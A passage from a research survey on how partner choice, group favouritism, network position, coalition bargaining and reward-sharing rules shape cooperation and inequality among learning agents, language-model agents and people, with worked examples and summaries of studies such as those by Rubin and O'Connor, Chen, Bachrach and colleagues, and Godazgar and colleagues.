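There is fairly direct evidence that choosing partners by endowment increases inequality. Besides their own result, Stallen and colleagues cite *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, an experiment in which people cooperated more with wealthier partners to keep their connections to them, which made the whole network more unequal. Unequal starting endowments also increased cooperation in that experiment. The effects of inequality may depend on whether people can see it. In *Inequality and Visibility of Wealth in Experimental Social Networks*, making wealth visible reduced cooperation, the number of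 connections and overall wealth, while high starting inequality alone did little harm.

The effect of choosing partners by conduct is less clear. *The emergence of inequality in social groups* analysed data from 33 existing experiments on cooperation in networks and found no systematic effect of reputation on inequality, though reputation may matter only in certain kinds of network. Part of the difficulty is that a single coefficient does not separate how widely payoffs vary from how closely they match each agent's cooperation, as *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* does. If defectors earn less because others avoid them, payoffs vary more but also match conduct better. By contrast, when agents choose partners by endowment, a generous poor agent can end up far behind a stingy rich one.

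### Learners that judge by colour

When an agent can't see a candidate's ability or conduct, it may choose by a visible trait that usually goes with it, which is known as statistical discrimination. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (2021), Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues studied this with reinforcement-learning agents that needed partners to row across a river and collect rewards. Paddling was efficient if both partners did it, but left an agent worse off if its partner only flailed. Every agent was purple or teal and wore a badge that identified it throughout an episode of two or eight races.

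Each learner trained with a community of 20 agents whose behaviour no longer changed. Half of these agents were purple and half were teal. Separately, half paddled and half flailed. The communities differed only in how closely colour matched behaviour, from no connection to a perfect one. In the test, the learners met unfamiliar agents whose colour did not predict their behaviour.

In a simple model of what a learner could gain by looking past colour, a race is worth 3 with a good partner and 0 with a bad one, and half the partners of the learner's favourite colour are good. Over eight races, a learner that picks a partner by colour and never switches earns 12 on average. One that leaves bad partners but keeps picking the same colour earns about 21. One that watches everyone in the first race and then picks only good partners earns 22.5. Over two races, the three strategies earn 3, 3.75 and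 4.5, so looking past colour adds much less.

The table shows the learners' average scores on an index that is positive when an agent chooses partners mainly by colour and negative when it chooses mainly by behaviour. Random choice scores between about −10 and 10, and choosing only by colour scores between 28 and 48.

| Memory of earlier races | Races per episode | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
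| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Learners that trained with more races discriminated less, and only those with memory became less biased between the first race and the last. Discrimination also rose roughly in line with the bias of the training community. Learners from unbiased communities scored slightly below zero for discrimination, while some from highly biased ones chose by colour almost as strongly as possible. The simple model had predicted a jump at a threshold, because its agents fully exploit any connection they can detect. Since the response was gradual instead, even partly reducing training bias can lower discrimination.

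But no type of learner reliably ignored colour after training in a biased community, even when it had memory, used the more advanced of the two learning algorithms and had eight rowing races, enough to try all five possible partners. Overall, the learners behaved most like the agent that never leaves a bad partner. A good rower of the disfavoured colour may therefore get few chances to show its ability.

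### Leaving partners who offer a bad split

Agents may also keep to their own group because the other group treats them badly. In *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, Rubin and O'Connor simulated researchers who choose collaborators and divide the credit. The simulation began with an unequal convention of the kind that can emerge between groups with different tags. Two members of the same group split 10 units of credit evenly, but in a mixed pair the majority member got 6 and the minority member 4. Each researcher could have only a few collaborators at once. Both partners had to agree to start a collaboration, but either could end it.

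At first, agents accepted partners from either group because even a payoff of 4 was better than nothing. Once minority agents had as many collaborators as they could manage, they began to replace partnerships worth 4 with ones worth 5 inside their own group. Majority agents got 6 from the mixed partnerships, but they could not stop partners from leaving and had to work with each other. The share of collaborations within groups reliably reached at least 95%, as long as the minority had enough members to fill all their partnerships with each other.

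By then, hardly anyone was receiving 4, so the actual splits were almost perfectly equal. Being able to leave had protected the minority from bad terms, but the convention behind those terms remained.

If some agents are more productive, the other group can cause the same separation. Rubin and O'Connor considered an established group and a less established one that always split the earnings from mixed pairs 60–40. The table shows what a member of each group gets with a partner from its own group and with one from the other group.

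| Earned by two established, one of each, two less established | Established: own group / mixed | Less established: own group / mixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 5 / 6 | 5 / 4 | Less established agents refuse mixed pairs |
| 15, 14, 10 | 7.5 / 8.4 | 5 / 5.6 | Both prefer mixed pairs |
| 18, 13, 10 | 9 / 7.8 | 5 / 5.2 | Established agents refuse mixed pairs |

The cases in the top and bottom rows lead to the same divided network for opposite reasons. Fairer splits would bring the groups together in the top row, but would make established agents even less interested in collaborating in the bottom row, where less established agents are already willing to accept 40%. A record of who refused whom would distinguish these cases, but a map of collaborations would not.

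Rubin and O'Connor also let agents change their demands and their partners at the same time. The groups then separated only partly, because minority agents dropped partners who demanded 6 and kept those who demanded 5. On a scale where 0 means that collaborations ignore group membership and 1 means that none cross between groups, separation reached 0.49 in one run where most of the majority demanded 6, and 0.10 in another where even splits were common. A majority agent that lost all its minority partners stopped revising its demand because it had no one left to learn from. Leaving a greedy partner therefore protects the agent that leaves, but it can also keep the partner from lowering its demand.

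### Inequality from the network alone

This kind of inequality can arise without groups. *Structural Inequality in Collaboration Networks* (Ventura, 2022) simulated 100 agents that were identical except for their positions in a fixed network. Each made the same demand of all its partners and occasionally switched to whichever demand would have earned it the most in the previous round.

In Ventura's simulations, when every agent had the same number of partners and could demand 10%, 50% or 90%, all of them came to ask for half. In a network where a few agents had many partners and most had very few, only 72% did. Agents that asked for 90% had 3.6 partners on average, while those that asked for 10% had 1.2. Ventura found the same pattern when he ran the model on two real networks of scientific collaborators.

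An agent with one partner must adapt to that partner's demand. If the partner demands 90%, the agent's best reply is to ask for 10%. With two partners, asking for 10% is the best reply only if both demand 90%, which happens one time in nine when demands are random. With five partners, the chance that asking for 10% is a best reply is about 2.5%. Agents with more partners can lose some deals and still gain from others, so they are less likely to settle for a small share.

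This advantage reverses when the possible demands are 40%, 50% and 60%. Asking for 40% is then nearly as good as asking for more, and it never fails. It is the best reply to two random partners 55% of the time and to five random partners 85% of the time. Well-connected agents therefore tend to ask for 40% and get the smaller shares.

They still earn more overall because they have more deals. The Gini coefficient was about 0.52 with the wider range of demands and 0.40 with the narrower one. If every agent asked for half, earnings would be proportional to the number of partners, and a large network of this type would still have a coefficient of about 0.42. Most of the inequality therefore comes from differences in how many partners agents have rather than how they split each deal, so fairer splits would remove little of it.

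### Paying agents to work across groups

Schneider, Rubin and O'Connor, in *Promoting Diverse Collaborations*, used the model of changing demands and partners to examine possible remedies. Adding more minority agents to a community with an established convention would not help. The newcomers would meet majority agents who demand 6, learn that their best reply is to ask for 4, and eventually avoid them as others had. Grants that let agents take on an extra collaborator from the other group would produce more mixed teams, but minority agents would accept bad splits in them because refusing would leave the place empty.

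A third option is to increase what mixed teams earn. Suppose the convention gives the majority member 60%, and a bonus raises the team's total from 10 to 15. The majority member then gets 9 and the minority member gets 6. Both earn more than the 5 they would get from an equal split within their own groups, but the majority member now earns 3 more than the minority member.

The size of the bonus affects whether minority agents have reason to accept unfair offers. With a bonus of 12.5%, an evenly split mixed project gives each partner about 5.6, while an unfair one gives the minority member 4.5. Minority agents therefore have reason to seek fair partners in the other group and still refuse unfair ones. In the simulations, the proportion of mixed collaborations that were unfair fell at this bonus level. Once the bonus exceeds 25%, the minority's 40% share is worth more than 5, and even unfair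 offers become attractive. The number of unfair collaborations rose steeply with larger bonuses, mainly because mixed collaborations of all kinds became more common.

When the simulations began with groups partly separated and discrimination common, larger bonuses also increased the proportion of unfair collaborations. Schneider and colleagues expect the groups to separate again when such a programme ends, with the majority keeping the advantages it gained while the programme ran. They suggest combining incentives for mixed teams with better standards for awarding credit, to improve both inclusion and the terms of collaboration.

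### Why language-model agents favour their group

Language-model agents also favour their own group, but for different reasons than Rubin and O'Connor's simulated researchers. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) split eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the agent's own group minus those given to the other. The study covered 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

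A group name alone had a large effect only when agents gave up nothing by giving. In that version, GPT-4.1 mini favoured its own group by 6.2 points before the agents had any shared history. When the model could keep points for itself, this favouritism fell to 1.8 points, but playing the ten rounds added another 3.8. For 11 of the OpenAI models, shared history added about 3.5 to 8 points when they could keep points for themselves, and the added favouritism often extended to strangers with the same group name.

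To find out why history mattered, Chen replaced the real history with invented records. Agents showed little or no favouritism after reading that everyone had shared equally. When the records showed their own group favouring the other group, all the models favoured the other group too. GPT-6 Astra had split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies during ordinary play, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a record in which each group favoured itself. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

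An individual's conduct could override the group's. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. These tests hid the group names, and when the names were visible, some medium-sized models moved back towards their own group. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt, so Chen makes the strongest claims about history only for nine models in which the effect held under every wording.

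Wealth had a different effect on these agents than on Stallen and colleagues' participants. Chen gave three groups unequal wealth and offered each agent a free move to another group. No agent accepted on eight of the 15 models, and at most 10% did on six others. Poor agents usually said they stayed because their own group had been good to them. When a richer group invited them, 93% of GPT-4o agents moved, but almost no agents on several newer models did. During the first ten rounds, the poorest group gained more than the richest on 11 of the models. Showing everyone's wealth reduced favouritism on GPT-4.1 mini from 6.7 points to 4.0.

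But these agents were giving points away, not choosing partners for a joint job, so they had nothing special to gain from a rich recipient. They might act more like people if a wealthy partner could increase their own earnings. Benchmarks with fixed teams would not reveal this because, as *Not Birds of a Feather* points out, they cannot detect bias in how agents choose partners.

### When trade stays inside a group

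Favouring one's own group can increase the group's wealth without helping most of its members. *Homophilic Effects on Economic Inequality* (Kohlrausch, Dias and Gonçalves, 2025) simulated 1,000 agents that repeatedly gambled part of their wealth with linked agents. Wealthy agents attracted more links. Members of group A were also more likely to link to each other, and members of group B less likely, so both groups tended to trade with A.

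The outcome depended on how strongly the rules protected the poorer agent in each exchange. If the parameter for protection is f, that agent wins with probability

1/2 + f × (difference in wealth) / (combined wealth).

The parameter f sets how strongly exchanges protect the poorer agent. At f = 0.3, an agent with wealth 1 wins 65% of the time against an agent with wealth 3. When protection was very weak (f = 0.01), the richest tenth of each group ended up with nearly all the wealth, whatever the agents' partner preferences. With f at 0.1 or more, a stronger preference for partners from group A moved wealth from group B to A, but the richest members of A gained most. At f = 0.3, a strong preference left the other 90% of A poorer, while a very slight preference helped A's middle and lower classes a little.

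In this model, exchange moves wealth between agents but never creates any. An agent without partners therefore avoids losses and misses no gains from working together, so the simulation understates the harm of exclusion. Inequality may in turn strengthen group divisions. Martinez Vaquero (2023), in *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations*, found that economic inequality increased discrimination against other groups in a model where agents help each other according to reputation.

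Weaker agents might also choose to avoid stronger ones. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models agents that buy services from themselves or from others and can spend only what they have earned. If agents A and B spend all their money with each other, each holds half the money on average in the long run. If A instead buys only from itself while B keeps buying from A, A ends up with all of it. Trading is therefore worthwhile for A only if a dollar spent on B's services is at least twice as useful to A as a dollar spent on its own.

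Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans. Every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either human. The AI agents therefore never buy from the humans, so money that a human spends on an AI agent never returns. A human who keeps buying from the AI agents eventually has nothing to spend. In equilibrium, the humans trade only with each other or themselves and gain nothing from the AI agents' better services.

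This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that each agent spends its money in the same proportions forever and that only its long-run average benefit counts. It therefore ignores whatever a human gains from the AI agents before running out of money, and a human who cared about the near future might still buy from them. The proof also assumes that the benefit per dollar is fixed. If the humans could lower their prices until they offered better value for some service, the AI agents would have a reason to buy from them, and the proof would no longer apply.

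## Bargaining over who joins a team and what each member gets

When two agents bargain, either can block a deal, but when three bargain, two can agree and leave the third with nothing. Each agent then has to consider which teams might form without it, as well as how much to ask for. Cooperative game theory, which studies groups that can make binding agreements, starts from what every possible team could earn. Its two best-known solutions for dividing the reward are the Shapley value and the core.

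### The Shapley value and the core

Suppose agents join a team one at a time, and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the team's earnings. An agent's share then depends on when it arrives. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is the agent's average share over all possible orders. If v(S) is what a group S can earn, agent i's share is the average of

v(agents before i, plus i) − v(agents before i).

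Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, notes that the Shapley value is the only sharing rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never adds anything gets nothing, and an agent's share of two games combined is the sum of its shares in each.

The core is the set of splits that no subgroup can improve on by leaving, which means the members of every group S together receive at least v(S). Unlike the Shapley value, which is always a single split, the core may contain many splits or none.

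In the example from the start of this report, a pair that includes agent A earns 12, agents B and C together earn 6, and all three together still earn 12 because there is only one job. If they arrive in the order A, B, C, B adds 12 and the others add nothing. If they arrive in the order B, C, A, C adds 6 and A adds another 6. Each agent gets the average of what it adds over all six orders, which is 6 for A and 3 each for B and C.

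The core is empty in this case. A and B must receive at least 12 between them, which leaves nothing for C. A and C must also receive at least 12, which leaves nothing for B. But B and C could earn 6 together, so they would reject that split. Some pair can do better under any split, which is why the 9-to-3 deal between A and B was not perfectly stable.

The Shapley shares also differ from the shares these agents got by negotiating over many rounds, which were 9 for A and 1.5 for each of the others. The Shapley value is a benchmark for each agent's contribution, and negotiators may agree on a different split.

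### How the quota changes each agent's power

In a weighted voting game, each agent has a weight, and a team succeeds if its members' weights add up to at least a quota. The weights could be votes, staff or processors. Suppose three agents have weights of 3, 2 and 2, and a successful team earns 1.

| Quota | Teams that succeed | Shapley shares | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | any two agents, or all three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | empty |
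| 5 | the first agent with at least one other | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | the first agent gets everything |
| 6 or 7 | only all three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | every split |

With a quota of 4, the second agent to arrive always completes the team. Each agent is second in two of the six orders, so each gets a third. No split is in the core, because every pair would have to receive at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts each agent twice, so the agents would need at least 1.5 in total, but there is only 1 to share.

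With a quota of 5, the first agent completes the team whenever it arrives second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. Each of the others completes it only by arriving second, just after the first agent. In the core, the first agent and either partner must together receive the whole reward, which leaves nothing for the other partner. Since this applies to both partners, the first agent gets everything. The two smaller agents are like two buyers competing for one item. If they refused to join separately, the first agent would earn nothing either, but the core does not reflect this power because the two cannot succeed on their own.

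The first agent has 43% of the total weight in all three cases, but its Shapley share is 33% or 67% depending on the quota. Equal Shapley shares can also arise in very different situations. Any two agents can leave out the third when the quota is 4, but every agent has a veto when it is 6.

Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority, so the smallest has as much power to form one as the others do.

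### What a veto protects

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) found large effects from a similar change of quota among language-model agents. One model played three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. One representative chose one plan for all three to vote on. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

GPT-4.1 agents played two versions of 12 games with conflicting interests under each voting rule. By majority vote, they passed 15 of 24 plans, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. When the vote had to be unanimous, they passed only two plans, both of which benefited all three groups. Requiring unanimity protected groups from losses, but they seldom gained, even though every game offered one plan that would have helped all three.

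A second experiment, using Qwen3-Next-80B, traced the missed gains to the agent that chose the plan. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, and everyone got the fallback. In all 60 games, the representative at risk of a loss asked for a plan that would help everyone, but such a plan passed in only six.

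The proposer already knew all the payoffs and had been reminded that it needed three votes, but adding a count of how many groups would gain from each plan still raised the number of successful games from six to 31. That is about what random choice would have achieved, since two of the four plans in each game helped everyone. A veto lets an agent block a proposal, but the proposer still chooses what to propose.

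### Learners that negotiate teams and shares

Before language-model agents became common, Bachrach and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learners could work out such bargains from experience. Each game had five agents with random weights, mostly around 6, and a team needed a total weight of 15. The agents learned over 500,000 games, using one of two negotiation protocols:

- In Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent named a team and a division of the reward. If everyone on the team accepted, the game ended. If anyone refused, either the program picked a new proposer or the game ended with no reward.
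- In Team Patches, agents moved around a grid and set the share they wanted. A team formed when the agents standing on one coloured patch had enough weight and their demands did not exceed the reward.

In the first protocol, the researchers compared the learners with hand-written programs. A learner earned 20.3% of the reward on average, while a program that aimed for a share proportional to its weight earned 17.8% in the same position. A program that used Shapley values earned 18.5%. (Five agents cannot average more than 20% each, so the learners' figure must be slightly too high.)

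The hand-written programs were fairly weak opponents. They rejected half of the offers that exactly met their target, and so risked ending up without a team. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that a program tuned to the protocol might beat the learners. Learning had the advantage of working under both protocols without anyone writing new negotiation rules.

The learners' average earnings were close to their Shapley values in both protocols. However, very unequal positions were rare, so equal average earnings would also have been fairly close. When positions were very unequal, strong agents earned less than their Shapley value and weak ones earned more. Telling the agents everyone's Shapley value did not remove this pattern, so they were probably not just misjudging their own power.

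Rewards in Team Patches also depended on location. The agent with the highest weight earned less the farther it started from a patch, because weaker agents had time to form a team before it arrived. A Shapley value calculated from weights alone leaves out this source of bargaining power.

People also divide rewards more equally than theory predicts in some team negotiations. In theory, a proposer who needs one more vote should seek it from the person who expects to get the least if talks continue, and offer that person almost nothing. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) tested this with groups of three people under majority rule. Outcomes became more equal as the game grew more complex, going from one round of bargaining to as many as three. Proposers find it harder to exploit a weak position when they have to reason several steps ahead to recognise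 it.

### Stable teams of language-model agents

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied only who joins whom, without bargaining over shares. Six agents formed teams to answer questions, and each team's members split its value evenly. Two agents ran on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, one agent could move to another team or work alone. The arrangement counted as stable if no agent said it would prefer to move.

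Agents reached a stable arrangement in 42% of episodes with a standard prompt and 58% when told to reason step by step. A prompt that guided them through each team's skills, overlaps, likely value and coordination costs raised the rate to 73%.

When team members split rewards evenly, there may be no stable arrangement of teams. In an example from the same paper, a highly capable agent H earns 0.85 alone and a less capable agent L earns 0.25. Together they earn 0.63, or about 0.32 each, because L adds no new skill and coordinating reduces their reward. L therefore gains by joining H, and H gains by leaving. Because L does not need H's consent to join, this cycle repeats. If H could refuse, both would work alone and earn a total of 1.10 instead of 0.63.

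Guo and colleagues prove that a stable arrangement exists under certain conditions, but the proof does not cover the agents they tested. It assumes that any move that benefits an agent also raises the total value, which is not true of L's move. It also assumes that agents can recognise fairly small differences in value. In this experiment, they would have to detect differences of about 0.04, but the models were unreliable below 0.14 to 0.22.

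A second theorem allows for such errors and gives a minimum probability of stability, which the researchers put at 35%. It assumes that errors in different decisions are independent. The 35% also depends on a success rate of about 90% that they measured in the experiment. Using the theorem's own lower limit for that rate, 38%, reduces the minimum to about 14%.

A stable arrangement was not necessarily good for its members. Under the formula that defines a team's value, each of the six agents would earn between 0.51 and 0.57 alone but less than 0.20 in any team. All six should therefore have worked alone, but the average team had about two members. The agents may have stayed in teams because they expected teamwork to help, despite the formula.

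*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives another minimum probability that a language-model team is stable. This minimum is 100% minus each agent's error rate and an allowance for decisions that need more steps of reasoning than the agents can manage. With 16 agents that each have a 5% error rate, it is at most 20%. Like the results of Guo and colleagues, it covers only agents that leave one at a time. Two agents might still gain by leaving together, which a split in the core would rule out.

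A central program may also choose the team. Eslami simulated a program that keeps adding the most useful agent until adding another would make the overall result worse. It used about two of the eight available agents on average and achieved 99.5% of the best possible result, compared with 39% when all eight were used. The agents were lists of skill scores, so these figures may not apply to language models.

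Even so, the simulation shows how efficient selection can leave most agents without work. If two agents have the same skill, the second adds little once the first has joined, so one may get every job although both are equally good. The Shapley value would give them equal credit, but it might not lie in the core. The classic proof that it does applies when agents add more value to larger teams, but agents with overlapping skills add less.

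### How an AI label changes people's deals

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested whether labelling players as Human or AI affected who was included and on what terms when the players' actual positions were equal. They analysed 2,234 people in the United States who bargained online in groups of three. All the players were human, but each saw the other two labelled as Human or AI and did not know their own label.

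Each group divided 12 points per round for ten rounds, with the same members and labels throughout. Players proposed splits by choosing a position on a shared grid. A deal became final when at least two players had stayed on the same split for ten seconds, and the third could join them during that time. Anyone who did not join earned nothing. Each point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. One randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

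In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled Human. The gap was £0.223 when two of the three players had the Human label and £0.117 when two had the AI label. The gap did not clearly change over the ten rounds.

A player's average earnings equal the share of rounds in which they were part of the deal multiplied by their average pay in those rounds. The gap between two groups can therefore be divided as follows:

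- Inclusion: the difference in inclusion rates × the average of the two groups' pay when included.
- Terms: the difference in pay when included × the average of the two inclusion rates.

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% | £0.044 (29%) |
| Average pay when included | £0.996 | £0.873 | £0.106 (71%) |
| Average pay over all rounds | £0.879 | £0.729 | £0.150 |

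The total here is £0.150 instead of £0.154 because this calculation weights each round a person played equally, while the earlier averages weight each person equally.

This method treats the two groups symmetrically. The calculation for A and B at the start of this report instead assumed that B worked every round at its usual pay, and attributed 6 of the 7.5 gap to terms. The symmetric method would attribute only 4.5 to terms, because A and B differed so much in how often they worked. In the AI-label experiment, the groups' inclusion rates were close, so the choice of method matters little. Terms account for 69% to 73% of the gap, depending on which group's inclusion rate is used.

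Players labelled AI got worse terms from the opening offers onward. When players labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the Human opponent 3.3 points on average and the AI opponent 2.4. Players labelled AI did much the same, offering the Human opponent 3.2 and the AI opponent 2.6, because they did not know that they were labelled AI too. In deals that all three players accepted, the Human label was worth an extra £0.117 per round.

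Whether players were included in a deal and how much they received were partly linked, because players could avoid exclusion by accepting a poor share. The last player to join a three-way deal received about 2.6 points fewer than the first. Some players who would otherwise have earned nothing probably joined late for a small amount, which counts as worse terms in the decomposition. Players labelled AI received about half a point less even after the researchers accounted for the order of joining.

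The gap was similar whether the instructions said that AI players might be acting for people (£0.148) or described them as independent agents (£0.160). The description could still have a small effect, but the results give no reason to expect that people represented by an AI would avoid the penalty.

The experiment measures how people respond to the AI label, not how well AI systems bargain. A real AI agent might do better or worse than these players. It could hold out for more, accept a low offer sooner or make proposals that people find strange. It might also know that others see it as an AI and adjust its demands, which the players could not do. Nearly a third of the people who joined a group were missing from the final analysis, and Godazgar and colleagues do not report whether that share differed by label.

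### When exclusion explains the gap

An earlier paper, *An Experiment on Gender Representation in Majoritarian Bargaining* (Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues, 2023), used almost the same game to study gender and found that exclusion mattered most. Players saw silhouettes indicating each person's gender. In groups of two men and one woman at Maastricht University, men earned 21% more than women. This means women earned about 17% less than men, nearly the same shortfall as for players labelled AI.

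When a man and a woman made a deal, they received almost equal shares, but 42% of final deals left the woman out. If every deal had been an even split between two players, the woman would have been in 58% of deals and each man in 71%. Each man would then have earned about 22% more than the woman, so exclusion alone is enough to produce a gap of the observed size.

The two experiments differed in other ways, so their results do not show that people generally exclude women but give AI agents bad terms. Most deals in the gender experiment were between two players, whereas 58% of those in the AI-label experiment included all three. When two-player deals are common, a disadvantaged player is more likely to get nothing than a small share. The gender experiment also formed new groups every round, so players could not build a relationship with the same partners.

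Since the women lost money mainly through exclusion, a guaranteed minimum share would have helped them less than the players labelled AI.

Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gender Gap in Multilateral Negotiations Through Institutional Changes*, tested three remedies in groups of two men and one woman. Under the original rules, men earned 16% more than women, again because women were more often left out. Men also made the opening offer more often, so one remedy required everyone to make an offer before bargaining began. The gap did not close under this rule, and its estimated size rose to 27%. Hiding the players' gender reduced the gap to 1.1%, which suggests that women were not simply worse at this kind of bargaining.

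The third remedy let players make binding offers. Once two players had made the same binding offer, neither could back out. Under the original rules, provisional deals between a man and a woman broke up more often than those between two men. With binding offers, the mixed deals became more stable and women became more popular as partners. Women then earned slightly more than men, though the difference was not statistically significant.

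## Transfers, contracts and team rewards that change the incentive to cooperate

In most of the games in the last section, the agents only had to divide a fixed reward. When they have to cooperate to earn the reward, the sharing rule also affects its size. An agent that receives part of its partner's reward has a reason to help that partner. A designer can set such a rule, or the agents can agree on one themselves.

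### How much reward agents have to share

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. Suppose each agent keeps a share s of its reward and passes on the rest. Cooperating then costs the agent only s × c, because it would have passed on part of that c anyway. It also gets back (1 − s) × b from what its partner gains. Cooperation pays when

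(1 − s) × b ≥ s × c, or s ≤ b/(b + c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for s is 0.75. If both agents keep that share of their payoffs and cooperate, each passes on 0.75 and gets 0.75 back, so both still earn 3. The agreement changes payoffs only when one agent defects and the other cooperates. The transfers then lower the defector's payoff from 4 to 3 and raise its partner's from 0 to 1, so the defector earns no more than it would by cooperating. If s is slightly lower, cooperating is strictly better whatever the partner does.

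*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calls this threshold the self-interest level of a game. It usually falls as groups grow. If each act of cooperation reduces the cooperator's reward by c and spreads b evenly over the other n − 1 agents, the threshold is b/(b + (n − 1)c). With b = 3c, that is 0.6 for three agents and 0.25 for ten. Agents can keep more of their reward if they transfer it only to those whose actions affect them. In a ring where each agent helps only one neighbour, the threshold stays at 0.75 for any ring size if each agent transfers reward only to its helper.

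These transfers require a binding agreement and a reward that all agents value equally, such as money. Agents may also refuse to sign the agreement. In some dilemmas, defecting is best only against a cooperator, and an agent that expects its partner to cooperate anyway has no reason to give up part of its reward.

### When one agent's help is worth more

Now suppose each agent earns 1 without cooperation and gives up that 1 to cooperate. Agent 1's help is worth 6 to agent 2, while agent 2's help is worth only 2 to agent 1, so if both cooperate, agent 1 earns 2 and agent 2 earns 6. Agent 1 is willing to cooperate as long as s is at most 6/7, because even a small share of 6 makes up for what it gives up. Agent 2 needs a larger share back because its help creates only 2, so it cooperates only if s is at most 2/3. The agent whose help is worth less therefore sets the limit on s for both to cooperate.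 At s = 2/3, the payoffs move from 2 and 6 to 10/3 and 14/3, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.08.

The gap narrows because both agents pass on the same fraction, which is a larger amount for the richer one. If the fractions differ, the gap can widen. The agents transfer the least reward when agent 1 passes on 5/11 of its reward and agent 2 passes on 1/11. Agent 1 has to offer a large fraction because agent 2's help adds so little to the reward they share. The payoffs are then 1.64 and 6.36, because agent 1, the poorer agent, gives more than it receives.

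Willis and colleagues describe a case where one player must transfer more than is needed to secure the other's cooperation. One player's rewards are three times as large as the other's, so mutual cooperation earns them 9 and 3. If the poorer player gives half of its reward to the richer one, the richer player must also give up half of its own, or 4.5 units, so that it isn't tempted to defect. Only 0.5 units, 1/18 of the richer player's reward, are needed to secure the poorer player's cooperation. Returning the other 4 units to the richer player unconditionally would make defecting tempting again. If the poorer player receives them, both end up with 6. A third party could instead pay them out only to players who cooperated, for example so that the two end up with 8 and 4.

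### Thresholds in games played over time

When a game has many moves, agents can cooperate to different degrees and there is usually no simple formula for the threshold. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the threshold with reinforcement learners. They trained groups in which each agent kept all its reward, then lowered s step by step. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically significantly lower than the highest they measured.

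| Environment | Agents | What creates the apparent conflict | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | Apples stop regrowing if agents pick a patch bare | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | Apples grow only if some agents clean a river | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Some mushrooms reward the eater and others reward the group | Not a social dilemma |

In Commons Harvest, total reward rose from 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward (s = 0.33) to 540 when each kept 29% (s = 0.29) and passed about 12% to each of the six others. In one recording of Clean Up, an agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and received all its reward from the others.

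In Externality Mushrooms, eating the mushrooms that reward everyone makes more of them grow, which eventually benefits even a selfish agent, so the game is not the dilemma it appeared to be. Learners that started out in a full group did not discover this, and the obstacle was learning rather than their incentives. Sharing rewards slightly reduced the total reward.

The estimates come from five training runs per setting with one learning algorithm, and they depend on the agents' earlier training. Agents that had first trained alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, learned to cooperate even when s was slightly above the thresholds, though more slowly.

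### Other ways to pay for cooperation

Passing on a fixed share is only one option, and the alternatives need different information.

| Design | Who pays | What must be observable | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team reward | Everyone, by pooling all reward | The group's total | Free-riding on others' effort |
| Gifts | The giver, from its own reward | Which actions helped the giver | Unseen help earns nothing |
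| Learned incentive payments | The giver or an outside source | The recipient's actions, rewards and way of learning | The payer exploits the recipient |
| Tradable reward shares | The buyer | What a share is likely to be worth | No agreement on a price |
| Binding contracts | Whoever the terms name | Whether each side has met the terms | One-sided or incomplete terms |
| Aversion to unequal outcomes | No one, since the penalty is internal | Everyone's rewards | No means of changing others' behaviour |
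| Credit for contribution | The group, from its joint reward | What the group would earn without each member | Poor estimates of contribution |

A full team reward (s = 1/n) removes the conflict between agents only if the pool also accounts for their effort. Suppose an agent's help adds 3 to the pool but takes effort worth 1, which the pool doesn't cover. The agent gets back 1.5 in a pair but only 0.75 in a group of four, where it does better to free-ride. A full team reward also makes learning harder, because an agent that did nothing receives the same reward as one that did the work, so neither can easily tell what its own actions achieved. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is why their agents did best at the estimated threshold in both real dilemmas, rather than with a full team reward.

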